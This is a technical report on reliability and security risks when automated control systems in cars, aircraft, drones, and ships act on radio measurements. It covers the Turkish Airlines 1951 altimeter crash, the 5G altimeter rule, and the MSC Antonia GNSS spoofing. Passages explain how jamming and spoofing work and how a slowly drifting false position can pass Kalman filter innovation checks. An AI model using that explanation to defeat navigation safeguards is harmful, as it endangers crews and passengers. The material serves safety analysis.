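# Safety and reliability risks when AI agents in critical infrastructure rely on wireless sensing for real-time control

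## How a radio measurement becomes a machine's action

Wireless sensing means inferring position, distance, speed or presence from how radio signals travel, reflect or arrive. Cars use it to brake, ships and aircraft use it to navigate, drones use it to hover in place, and some factory robots use it to stop when a person comes near. Radio works in the dark, and rain and fog usually affect it less than they affect cameras. In many of these machines, software acts on the measurement within a fraction of a second, before a person could check it, so an error in the measured distance can directly cause the machine to move incorrectly.

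In this report, an AI agent is software that chooses physical actions from estimates of the world, with little or no human approval of each action. It usually has learned parts, which engineers train on data instead of writing out as rules. An automated driving system is an AI agent, and so is a drone's flight software when it picks its own path. A screen that shows a navigator the ship's position is not, because a person still decides what to do. Some of the cases below involve older automation with fixed rules, such as an airliner's automatic throttle. They are relevant because the throttle, like a neural network, relies on a sensor's measurement of height or distance and has no way to know the true value.

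### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring, estimating, deciding and acting. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, the radar transmits a signal and receives echoes from the car ahead, the guardrail and the road surface. Electronics digitise the echoes and sort their energy by distance, speed and direction. A threshold then discards the weak returns, leaving a sparse set of points. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Tracking software groups the points into objects and estimates each object's position, speed and orientation. The decision stage predicts whether the paths will cross and how soon. If it predicts a collision soon enough, the brakes engage and the car slows. The next echoes then return from a different distance, and the cycle repeats.

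Each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that the threshold removes weak responses before any learned software receives the data, so a network that reads the points cannot recover a pedestrian whose echo fell below the threshold. Errors also pass from stage to stage. If the radar on a car travelling at 30 m/s measures the distance to a stationary car as 15 m too long, braking starts half a second late. An error in another vehicle's heading (the direction it points) leads to errors in its predicted path, then in the collision assessment, and finally in the timing of belts and airbags.

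Feedback protects a machine from some sensor errors but not from others. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, reports that a closed loop resists noise much as it resists gusts of wind, and that flight controllers can withstand most vibrations above about 5 Hz that attackers induce in their gyroscopes. It also reports that the loop tries to cancel any error the sensor shows, even a false one. For example, if a hovering drone's satellite-navigation reading shifts 5 m east while the drone stays still, the controller flies the drone 5 m west to compensate. The log then shows zero error, although the drone is 5 m from where it should be.

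A measurement needs to be recent as well as accurate, because a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in the tenth of a second that processing might take. When a robot receives its commands over a wireless link, those commands can also be lost. *Closed-Loop Integrated Sensing, Communication, and Control for Efficient Drone Flight* (2026) therefore models sensing error and lost commands in one set of equations, for a drone that uses integrated sensing and communication, where a single radio network both carries the data and does the sensing.

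### Four ways of measuring by radio

Radio waves travel about 300,000 km in a second. A timing error of one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, therefore shifts a one-way distance measurement by 30 cm, according to GIM International's *GPS*, and an error of one microsecond shifts it by 300 m. For an echo, a one-nanosecond error shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, because the signal makes the trip twice.

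Radar measures distance from the delay of an echo. An object at distance d returns the signal after 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, so the echo from a car 50 m away arrives after a third of a microsecond. Most car radars measure this delay indirectly. They transmit a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises steadily, and compare the echo with the tone going out at that moment. Because the outgoing tone has risen in the meantime, the two frequencies differ by an amount proportional to the distance. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects by radar, gives the smallest difference in distance at which the radar can separate two objects as c/2B, where B is the span of frequencies in the chirp. A span of 1 GHz gives 15 cm. Radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, since an object's motion toward or away from the radar shifts the phase of its echo from one chirp to the next. The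 chirps must follow one another quickly because a longer interval lowers the highest speed that the radar can measure unambiguously. With a wavelength of 4 mm and 20 microseconds between chirps, that limit is 50 m/s, and anything faster appears at a wrong speed. The Doppler effect also gives only the part of the motion along the line of sight. A car crossing at a right angle produces no Doppler shift, so the software has to infer its sideways speed from successive positions.

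Satellite positioning measures a one-way delay. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission from an altitude of about 20,200 km, and the signal needs roughly 67 milliseconds to reach the ground. The receiver only listens. According to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from the US standards agency, the satellites' atomic clocks are accurate to within three nanoseconds, which is worth 90 cm. The clock in the receiver is far worse. Its error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as a fourth unknown beside the three coordinates, and that is why a position fix takes four satellites. Practitioners call the raw result a pseudorange, and Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation*, from a university course, writes it as

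p = ρ + d_orbit + c(dt − dT) + d_ion + d_trop + ε_multipath + ε_noise

where ρ is the true distance, d_orbit is the error in the satellite's stated orbit, dt and dT are the clock errors of satellite and receiver, and d_ion and d_trop are delays in two layers of the atmosphere. The last two terms stand for reflections and receiver noise. NIST puts the accuracy of the final position at 4.9 m. Because the traffic runs one way, a receiver cannot challenge the transmitter to prove where the signal came from.

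In two-way ranging, two devices exchange messages and never have to agree on the time. Device A sends a message, device B replies after a pause, and A subtracts the pause from the round trip and halves the rest. The weakness is that two clocks tick at slightly different rates. If they differ by 20 parts in a million and B pauses for a millisecond, the result is wrong by 10 nanoseconds, or 3 m. A third message almost removes this error. *AoI-FusionNet* (2026), which combines ranging with motion sensors, uses the formula

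T = (R_a R_b − D_a D_b) / 2(R_a + D_a)

where T is the flight time, R is the time each device waits for a reply and D is the pause each device makes before replying. The pauses now cancel, and a clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million distorts only the flight time itself, which amounts to less than a millimetre over 20 m. Ultra-wideband radios, which send very short pulses, work this way. They can be very good when the path is clear. *AoI-FusionNet* cautions, though, that the extra message does nothing about reflections or a blocked path, since the signals still take the detour.

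Wi-Fi sensing uses channel state information, which is a receiver's estimate of how walls, furniture and bodies have altered the signal at each frequency. The receiver needs this estimate to decode data. A person walking through the room changes the estimate, and software can infer presence or movement from the change. A short formula can convert a signal's delay into a distance, but there is usually no such formula for inferring presence or movement from channel state information. Systems use a learned model instead, which leaves engineers with fewer simple physical checks on the result.

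### Four kinds of trouble

Noise and multipath affect every receiver. Averaging a hundred independent readings cuts random noise to a tenth. Multipath occurs when reflections off surfaces make one signal arrive over several paths, and averaging does not reduce the resulting error while the machine and the surfaces stay put, because the error is the same in every reading. McGraw, Groves and Ashman's *Robust Positioning in the Presence of Multipath and NLOS GNSS Signals* gives a formula for the simplest satellite case, a single reflection on top of the direct signal in an idealised receiver. If the reflection is 40% as strong as the direct signal and travels 10 m further, the measured distance can be anywhere from 6.7 m too short to 2.9 m too long, depending on how the two waves line up. The problem is worse when a building blocks the direct path and only the reflection gets through. The measured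 distance is then always too long, with no upper limit on the error, and McGraw and colleagues note that a distant tall building occasionally produces errors of several kilometres.

Indoors the distances are smaller but the pattern is similar. *Evaluation of Grid-based Uncertainty Propagation for Collaborative Self-Calibration in Indoor Positioning Systems* (2025) reports 132,000 ultra-wideband measurements among twelve devices. With a clear path, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.28 m and 95% of errors were under 0.73 m. With the path blocked, half of the errors were still below 0.69 m but a quarter exceeded 3.79 m, a spread that an average would not show. A human body is enough to obstruct the path. *On-device Detection of Wearer-induced NLOS on Chest-worn UWB Tags* (2026) shows how a receiver can then miss the weakened first pulse and time a later, reflected one instead.

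Other people's transmitters, crowded frequencies, walls and tunnels can unintentionally cause interference and signal loss, which make the measurement noisier or stop it. If it stops completely, software can at least detect this and switch to a fallback, the action or state a machine adopts when it can no longer trust its measurements. Halting works as a fallback for a robot arm but not for an aircraft on approach.

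Equipment faults include a drifting clock, a misaligned antenna and a reading that freezes at its last value. In PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, the simplest safeguard is to run one estimator and switch to a spare motion sensor or compass after a failure. According to the PX4 documentation, this protects against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one that keeps sending bad data. Running several estimators in parallel on different combinations of these sensors, and comparing how consistent each one is, can isolate the bad sensor. This requires more computing power and at least two of each sensor.

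The two main forms of deliberate attack are jamming, which covers a signal with radio noise so that the measurement is lost, and spoofing, which supplies a false signal so that a wrong measurement looks valid. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024), by Geng, Wang and colleagues, reviews more than 200 publications and groups attacks on sensing systems by their point of entry: the object under observation, the source of the signal or the channel between them. An attacker can therefore make a car misread its surroundings without touching the car.

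A ghost target, an object the sensor reports that isn't there, has the same effect on the brakes whether a guardrail or an attacker produced it, but the cause matters for estimating how likely it is. Engineers can estimate how often random faults occur and how often two independent sensors fail together. An attacker chooses the timing and size of the error, may know which checks the machine runs, and can target two sensors at once, so failure rates from ordinary operation are of little use for estimating the risk of an attack.

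### What learned perception adds

Neural networks now do much of the processing that turns raw echoes into a list of objects, and they can fail on inputs unlike their training data even when the radio hardware works perfectly. The output may show no sign of the failure, because a wrong position or heading has the same format as a correct one.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes neural network estimates that are accurate on average but physically inconsistent with the radar echo, particularly in scenes not covered by the network's training data. The paper's method takes the network's estimate of a vehicle's position, size and heading and computes the echo that such a vehicle should produce, including the visible edges and the signature of the turning wheels. The software compares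 this with the received echo and corrects the heading if the two disagree. On 1,192 frames of real radar data, this improved heading accuracy by about 19% over the network alone. The gain is useful and requires no retraining, but much of the error remains.

A change of device can be enough to make a model's inputs unfamiliar. Radars differ in antenna layout, signal shape and built-in filtering, and Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained on one model of radar may learn patterns specific to that device's processing instead of anything general about radar. *CSI-Agent* (2026) tested an existing method, CORAL, on recognition from Wi-Fi channel state information. CORAL scored 0.98 out of 1 on the data source it had learned from, but 0.27 on different devices. More training data helps somewhat. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025) found that large-scale pretraining raised accuracy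 in unfamiliar settings by between 2.2% and 15.7%. The two studies are not directly comparable, but those gains look small next to CORAL's drop.

### Combining sensors

Few machines act on a single reading. Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate, and its standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter alternates between two steps. It predicts where the machine should be by now, from the last estimate and the known motion, and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. In one dimension, following Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, the correction is

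new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The bracketed difference is called the innovation, and the gain, K, is the share of it that the filter adds to the prediction.

If a prediction has a variance of 1 square metre and a satellite position has a variance of 4, the gain is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A satellite position 5 m from the prediction then moves the estimate by 1 m, and the estimate's variance drops to 0.8. Before accepting the measurement, most practical systems also run an innovation check, which tests whether the discrepancy, called the innovation, is larger than chance would explain. The innovation has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24 m, so 5 m is 2.2 standard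 deviations. A three-sigma check rejects only discrepancies beyond three standard deviations, or 6.7 m here, so the measurement passes.

An error of one metre may be harmless, but it can grow. Suppose the 5 m is a lasting error, say from a reflection, and uncertainty about the machine's motion brings P back to 1 before each new measurement. The estimate is then wrong by 1 m after the first update, 1.8 m after the second and about 4.5 m after the tenth, which can come after only one second. The innovation shrinks from 5 m to 4 m to 3.2 m, so the false measurement looks more plausible with every cycle. An error that grows slowly is worse. With these numbers, a measurement that drifts by 1 m per update never produces an innovation above 5 m, so the check never rejects it, however large the position error becomes. Real autopilots also check velocity and would probably catch such a crude drift,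 but the weakness is general because the filter checks each measurement against a prediction that earlier measurements have already distorted.

The mathematics assumes that errors average zero, follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, but multipath violates all three assumptions. Engineers usually determine the error variance R by testing beforehand, though Welch and Bishop note that measurement error often changes during use. In the indoor ultra-wideband study, the positioning algorithm assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If errors followed a bell curve of that width, fewer than one in a trillion would exceed 3.79 m, but on blocked paths one in four did. Raising R from 4 to 24 in the example cuts the gain to 0.04, so each bad measurement does less damage, but it also raises the rejection limit from 6.7 m to 15 m, so the filter accepts worse measurements. Receivers for safety-critical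 navigation also compute a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability.

Rejecting a measurement can be a mistake, because a large innovation shows that the prediction and the measurement disagree but not which is wrong. A drone that ignores its satellite receiver must rely on its other sensors. If these are only motion sensors, their errors build up within seconds, and after a while the satellite position may well be more accurate. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the manual page of another open-source autopilot, describes a compromise in which the filter rejects a satellite position that fails the check, but resets its own estimate to that position if the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds. The reset corrects the estimate if a glitch in the motion sensors caused the disagreement, but if the satellite signal is spoofed,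 it makes the drone navigate by the false position.

PX4 lets the operator choose between two modes. The default mode is designed for generally reliable satellite positioning and allows the reset when no other source of position is available. The manual calls the result "potentially dangerous" if someone switches satellite positioning on in mid-flight while the data are faulty. The alternative mode is designed for cases where the signal may be permanently lost, and it avoids resets as long as other sensors still supply position or velocity. Neither mode can detect a position that is already false when the drone starts up, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare it with. PX4 relies on the operator to notice that the map shows the wrong place.

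## Radio altimeters: the Turkish Airlines 1951 crash and the dispute over 5G

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above the ground by sending a signal downward and receiving the echo. The ordinary cockpit altimeter infers altitude from air pressure and can't detect the terrain below, so automatic landing systems rely on the radio altimeter close to the ground. Before Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed, its automation behaved as if the aircraft were below 27 ft when it was at 1,950 ft. An echo takes about 55 nanoseconds to return from 27 ft and about 4 microseconds from 1,950 ft.

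### The accident near Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, hit the ground 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. The Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2009) lists 135 people on board. Nine of them died and 120 were injured, according to the Board's final findings (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters. On the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 ft, while the right one was correct. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* puts the true height at that point at 1,950 ft. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the left system treated the false reading as valid and recorded no error, so the reading passed to several other systems, including the autothrottle, which controls engine power.

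For most of an approach, the autothrottle runs a feedback loop on airspeed, adding thrust when the aircraft slows below the speed the pilots have selected. Just above the runway, it instead moves the engines to idle so that the aircraft settles onto the ground. Boeing calls this last stage "retard flare", and FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports that it normally engages below 27 ft. The faulty altimeter's reading of −8 ft met this condition, so the engines went to idle. From then on, the autothrottle neither held the selected speed nor kept the aircraft within its safe flight envelope, as Dekker (2023) explains in a human factors report on the accident.

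The exact size of the error hardly mattered. A reading 100 ft too low would have been harmless at that height, while a reading of 20 ft would have done the same damage as −8 ft. Any error that took the reading below the logic's threshold would switch the speed loop off rather than just distort it.

The autopilot, meanwhile, kept flying the aircraft down the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the descent path. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it raised the nose to stay on the beam as the speed fell. Lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed times a coefficient that grows with the angle at which the wing meets the air. Holding the same path at 80% of the original speed takes a coefficient 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as large, but beyond a certain angle the wing cannot produce enough lift and stalls. Both systems worked as designed, given their inputs, but together they led to a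 stall.

### What the crew could see

The crew had about two minutes between the switch to retard flare and the crash at 10:26. AeroSafety World (2010), the Foundation's magazine, places the switch between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23, with the aircraft at 2,000 ft and 175 knots.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and it lined up only 5.5 nautical miles out. Under the published procedure, an aircraft meets the glideslope at 2,000 ft, 6.2 miles out. This one had to descend to the glideslope from above, which requires low power, so idle thrust seemed appropriate at first. According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch investigators concluded that the manoeuvre obscured the mode change.

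The left-hand display showed −8 ft, and Dekker notes that the crew had noticed trouble with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but they had no sign that the autothrottle was using it. No warning light or failure flag came on, and no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to retard flare. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the manuals contained no procedure for radio altimeter errors, and the pilots' training had not covered the system in enough detail for them to see why the fault mattered. When they tried to engage the second autopilot, it did not engage and the first one disconnected. AeroSafety World attributes this to several factors, including the settings required to run both autopilots together, so the failed attempt did not point clearly to the altimeter.

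The crew still had reason to abandon the landing, because the approach was not stable at 1,000 ft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they neglected or dismissed indications that they should climb away and try again. By the time they applied thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009* reports that they did so only when the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the controls, activated just below 500 ft.

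DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash* reports that the same altimeter problem had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings. Nobody had told the crew. In a case study for pilots, Albright (2016) writes that the radio altimeter system was the most frequent maintenance complaint on Turkish Airlines' 737-800s. He also writes that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could trigger the thrust cut in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit gave crews enough warning to catch it. Because the fault had occurred in two of eight landings, safety depended heavily on the pilots catching it every time.

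The accounts agree on the mechanism of the accident but still differ on how to divide the blame. The Dutch Safety Board attributed the accident to a "convergence of circumstances". Albright reads its report as blaming Boeing's design and barely mentioning the crew. Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 *New York Times* investigation that claimed almost the opposite, that the Dutch had left out or softened criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials.

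### Two altimeters and no comparison

The autothrottle was conventional automation with fixed rules, not an AI agent. A neural network that relied only on the left altimeter for height would have had the same weakness.

The right altimeter gave the correct height, but the autothrottle used the left one without comparing the two. A second sensor protects a machine only if its readings are checked against the first. When two altimeters disagree, a third source can help identify the faulty one. Even the pressure altimeter, which is too coarse for landing, could have ruled out the left altimeter's reading of −8 ft.

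The software would also need a sensible action when the sensors disagree. It could have kept holding speed until both altimeters agreed. That is safe at 2,000 ft, and doing it by mistake at 20 ft means a long or hard landing, which a pilot can usually correct. Cutting thrust at 2,000 ft is more dangerous because it removes the energy that keeps the aircraft flying. Boeing relied on the pilots instead, issuing a bulletin that, according to Wikipedia, advised 737 crews not to land with the autopilot or autothrottle when the radio altimeters disagree.

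### How a signal outside the band gets in

Interference can also make a radio altimeter give a false height. Radio altimeters work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. Satellite services and other low-power users used to occupy the neighbouring frequencies. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates commercial radio spectrum in the United States, opened the frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to high-power mobile networks. An auction will extend that range to 4.14 GHz, reducing the gap between mobile networks and altimeters from 220 to 60 MHz. The auction begins on 27 April 2027, according to SatNews' *FCC Sets April 27, 2027 Start Date for Upper C-Band Auction* (2026).

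A mobile signal can disturb an altimeter without using the altimeter's frequencies. An altimeter has to detect a faint echo, so its receiver amplifies strongly, and a filter in front of the amplifier weakens signals at other frequencies. No filter cuts off sharply at the edge of a band. It weakens signals more the further their frequencies are from the band, so it has to provide the same protection across a 60 MHz gap that it previously provided across 220 MHz. If enough of a strong neighbouring signal gets through, it overloads the amplifier. The echo then comes out weaker or disappears, and the amplifier can generate frequencies that were in neither signal.

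Every transmitter also leaks a little power outside its assigned band, which causes a separate problem. Leakage between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz reaches the altimeter on the same frequencies as the echo, so a filter that blocked it would block the echo too. Better altimeters can therefore solve only part of the problem, and the regulator also has to limit the leakage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the effects of interference in its final rule, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026). An affected altimeter may give no height or a wrong one. On some airliners, a wrong height could make the tail-strike protection push the nose down just above the runway. On others, it could remove the autothrottle's low-speed protection at low altitude, the same kind of protection that flight 1951 lost.

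### The dispute

Mobile operators planned to switch on the first band in January 2022. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Radio Altimeter Deadline Approaches (5G Spectrum)*, the FAA warned it would ground aircraft around the country unless the plans changed. The mobile and aviation industries compromised. Mobile operators delayed some stations and ran others at reduced power, and 21 licence holders, including Verizon and AT&T, voluntarily committed to limit power where necessary around 188 airports until January 2028. Many aircraft operators had to refit their altimeters, according to the FAA.

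Aviation's case is based on measurements of how much interference altimeters can tolerate. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the agency's assumptions were consistent with the susceptibility found in a 2020 assessment by RTCA, a body that writes aviation standards. The FAA concluded that current altimeters could not withstand the first band's full permitted power if the voluntary commitments lapsed. Boeing agreed that no existing altimeter is compatible with the second band, and Honeywell, which makes altimeters, agreed that none would meet the new standard.

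Others argue that harm has not appeared in service. One individual told the FAA that no systemic interference or unsafe behaviour had occurred and that the existing protections had kept flying safe without new equipment. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, made the narrower claim that recent studies show existing filters working better than expected. The service record deserves some weight, because operators have built tens of thousands of base stations in the first band. But it comes from a period of reduced power, flight restrictions and upgraded altimeters, so it is better evidence of how well those protections work than of what would happen without them. Aviation's tests and worst-case calculations establish that interference is possible, but not how often an ordinary flight would encounter it.

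By 2026 CTIA reported agreement on nearly all the technical questions, and much of the remaining argument was about distance. The FAA assumed that an altimeter must still work 35 ft from a base station antenna, while CTIA proposed minimum distances of 300 ft horizontally and 50 ft vertically. Power density falls with the square of distance, so a signal is about 73 times as strong at 35 ft as at 300 ft. Brazil's regulator had earlier found 35 ft too cautious, while Lockheed Martin thought it was not cautious enough. The FAA kept its figure, partly because its heliport guidance allows antennas as close as 45 ft to the centre of a landing area for small helicopters. It also held as a principle that safety at most sites could not make up for danger at a few.

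The same disagreement arose over towers that carry several base stations. CTIA cited a survey of nearly 12,500 sites in which 88% had one station and only one tower had three. In its own records, the agency found more than 230 places with three, and it kept a slightly smaller allowance for combined signals. CTIA's survey is the better guide to average risk, but the exceptions matter more for a standard that has to hold at every airport.

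### Regulation by required tolerance

The final rule, signed in July 2026, sets how much interference an altimeter must tolerate at each frequency while still working between 0 and 500 ft above the ground, without prescribing a design. The limits are in decibels, where 0 dB here means one watt per square metre in each megahertz of spectrum and every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

| Frequency (MHz) | Interference to tolerate (dBW/m² per MHz) | Use of the band after the auction |
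|---|---|---|
| 3,000–4,150 | 9.5 | Mobile networks from 3,700 to 4,140 |
| 4,150–4,160 | 6.5 | Empty guard band, which starts at 4,140 |
| 4,160–4,170 | −1 | Satellite services |
| 4,170–4,180 | −7 | Satellite services |
| 4,180–4,190 | −17 | Satellite services |
| 4,190–4,200 | −34 | Satellite services |
| 4,200–4,400 | −82 | Radio altimeters |

The limits rise again above 4,400 MHz, which leaves room for future mobile services there. The required tolerance drops by 91.5 dB, a factor of about 1.4 billion, from the mobile band to the altimeter band.

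The FAA checked these limits against the strongest base station that the FCC permits. At 35 ft, such a station produces 0.4 dBW/m² per MHz in one polarisation (one orientation of the radio wave). Adding a safety margin of 6 dB, or a factor of four, gives 6.4, which is 3.1 dB below the limit. For leakage into the altimeter band, the FAA started at −93, added the same margin and 5 dB for several stations at once, and got −82, which is exactly the limit. The 6 dB margin is therefore the only protection on the frequencies that an altimeter cannot filter.

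Pilots and manufacturers worried that if the published tolerance included the safety margin, others would treat it as permission to transmit up to that level. They asked for the figures to describe the expected interference instead. The FAA replied that it has authority over aircraft, not the radio environment. The safety argument therefore depends on two regulators, and a later change to the FCC's limits could use up the margin without any change to the aviation rule.

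The European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggested that the FAA wait until industry had finished validating a new altimeter standard, due in March 2027. The FAA declined because a delay would endanger its deadlines, and noted that no altimeter maker had called its limits unachievable. After the comment period, however, Honeywell reported that its tests had found a problem between 4,170 and 4,180 MHz, and the FAA relaxed that limit from −1 to −7. The change does not affect mobile networks, but it gives some support to the European view that validation was still finding unexpected problems.

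### Deadlines, costs and what the rule leaves out

US airlines and larger foreign airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, one day before mobile operators may start using the new frequencies. Nearly all other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The rule applies in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., and excludes small drones, which do not carry such altimeters. For almost four years, some aircraft will fly near the new transmitters with old altimeters. The FAA plans to bar airplanes in this group from low-visibility landings. It accepts that their collision and terrain warnings may be false or missing for a time, but judges that this is not an unsafe condition.

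Helicopters face a similar problem in Canada, where protections against 5G interference changed in July 2026. *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA wants to prohibit US-registered helicopters there from using automatic hover modes that depend on the altimeter, unless the altimeter has been shown to tolerate the interference. The agency says it is concerned about errors near the ground that neither the pilot nor the aircraft detects.

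The FAA counts 58,514 altimeters on 40,730 civil aircraft and estimates that replacing each one would cost $80,000 to $120,000 in an airplane and $40,000 in a helicopter. The civil total is $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and the military expects to spend another $3 billion to $4 billion. The agency could not quantify the safety benefit, so it calculated a break-even point. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, the benefit would equal the civil cost if the new altimeters prevented 339 to 502 deaths over their lifetime, about as many as one crash of a large airliner might cause. The calculation does not include the probability that such a crash would happen without the replacements.

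Winners of the spectrum auction will cover $3.8 billion to $5.6 billion of the civil cost through rebates to US operators, while foreign airlines pay for their own upgrades. In October 2026 the FCC proposed paying owners fixed sums based on the type of aircraft, the number of altimeters and the difficulty of the work (Ryan, 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*). It chose fixed sums over reimbursing actual expenses to simplify administration and avoid disputes over individual claims.

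In its rulemaking, the FAA set no requirement above 500 ft, arguing that interference there is less likely and leaves a crew more time to recover. The Air Line Pilots Association disagreed, citing the Flight 1951 crash at Amsterdam, in which the automation went wrong at about 2,000 ft and the crew reacted only near 500 ft. The FAA kept the 500 ft ceiling because the FCC limits base stations to a height of 450 ft and their signals weaken as an aircraft climbs. This reasoning is reasonable for mobile networks, but it does not address the pilots' point about time. The rule also does not change how an autothrottle responds to a false height from an internal fault like the one at Amsterdam.

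## Satellite positioning under jamming and spoofing, from ships to self-driving cars

The faulty altimeter on flight 1951 misled one aircraft, but a single transmitter can mislead satellite receivers across tens of kilometres. This is possible because satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground and most civilian signals carry no proof of origin. Merchant ships now regularly encounter jamming and spoofing, and automated cars use the same satellites.

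### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025, the 304 m container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah. Nobody was injured. The ship stayed aground for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026).

The ship's reported positions were certainly false at times. Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the position calculated by the ship's satellite receiver. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the AIS track before the grounding, including a position some 80 km inland. The false data probably also confused the first news reports. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* (2025) placed the ship about 100 nautical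 miles from Jeddah, but later accounts agree that it grounded on the Eliza Shoals.

The cause of the grounding is inferred from this track. In *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025), Steve Bomgardner of the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concludes that fake signals gave the crew a wrong position. He calls this jamming, but a fake signal that the receiver accepts is spoofing. Other reports are less certain than that headline. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says only that interference may have affected the ship, and Lloyd's List reports that its casualty analysts "suggested" it.

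An AIS track shows the position the receiver calculated, but not whether an autopilot was following it, which instruments the officers were using or when they noticed a problem. Schuler cites a count by Windward, another tracking company, of more than 180 vessels affected by interference in the Red Sea area in the first quarter of 2025, and very few of them can have run aground. Spoofing was probably part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why this ship grounded when others didn't. Sources also disagree about the route. Schuler has the ship coming from Sudan, to the southwest, while W.E. Cox Claims Group's *New Casualty* (2025) has it coming from Port Said, to the north.

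The crew had reason to be cautious. UK Maritime Trade Operations, which warns merchant ships of threats, had announced the day before that several vessels in the Red Sea were reporting interference lasting hours. Officers can check a position without satellites by using radar to find the distance and direction of the coast, a compass to take bearings to landmarks, and an echo sounder to measure the depth and compare it with the chart. They can catch the largest errors with simple arithmetic. A ship at 15 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) in six minutes, so a position that jumps 80 km in that time must be wrong. This check would miss a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one.

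The checks also have to be frequent. Raymaker and colleagues note that a large ship needs one to two nautical miles to stop or turn significantly. At 15 knots it covers a nautical mile in four minutes, so a comparison with radar every 15 minutes could come too late near a reef.

After the accident, the EU's naval mission in the region advised crews to use traditional navigation wherever interference was likely (MSCIO, *ATALANTA Weekly Report 06 JUN 12 JUN 25*, 2025). Three weeks later, it also recommended running drills and carrying a redundant navigation system or an extra satellite receiver (MSCIO, *ATALANTA Weekly Report 27 JUN 03 JUL 25*, 2025). An extra receiver helps mainly if it uses different satellites or frequencies, because two identical receivers on one ship are likely to accept the same false signal.

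### The scale of interference at sea and over cities

Raymaker and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, looked for spoofing in AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. For each ship, a Kalman filter predicted the next position from the previous ones. The software flagged a report if its position was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or was on land. It counted an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window were anomalous. A second stage kept only the places where several independent ships had anomalies at the same time, to exclude faulty transponders and tankers that falsify their own positions to evade sanctions.

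The method found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, and 31 zones where they clustered. Half of the episodes were shorter than about 40 minutes. The researchers consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 zones and suggestive in the other nine. Of the 22, 13 match outside reports and nine were new. As a check, they ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged no more than 1% of vessels at any port.

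The false tracks often had a regular shape. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in circles. Off Gaza, many ships appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, which any officer would recognise as wrong. Off Port Sudan, ships' reported positions jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long, which are harder to recognise as false because a real ship might sail one. In January 2025, the positions of the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 ships near it made the same jump. The latitude of these lines matched that of the MSC Antonia's false track to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about 1.1 m. This match is the best evidence that a transmitter caused the MSC Antonia's false positions, because a receiver fault on one ship could hardly produce it.

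For navigation safety, the study's main weakness is its 5 km threshold. The researchers chose it to exclude ordinary errors, and they describe their totals as a lower bound. But the method can't detect a shift of 500 m, which can put a ship on a reef. Schuler quotes Windward's finding that the average jump grew from 600 km to 6,300 km between late 2024 and early 2025. Jumps that large are probably less dangerous than small ones, because a crew will notice them.

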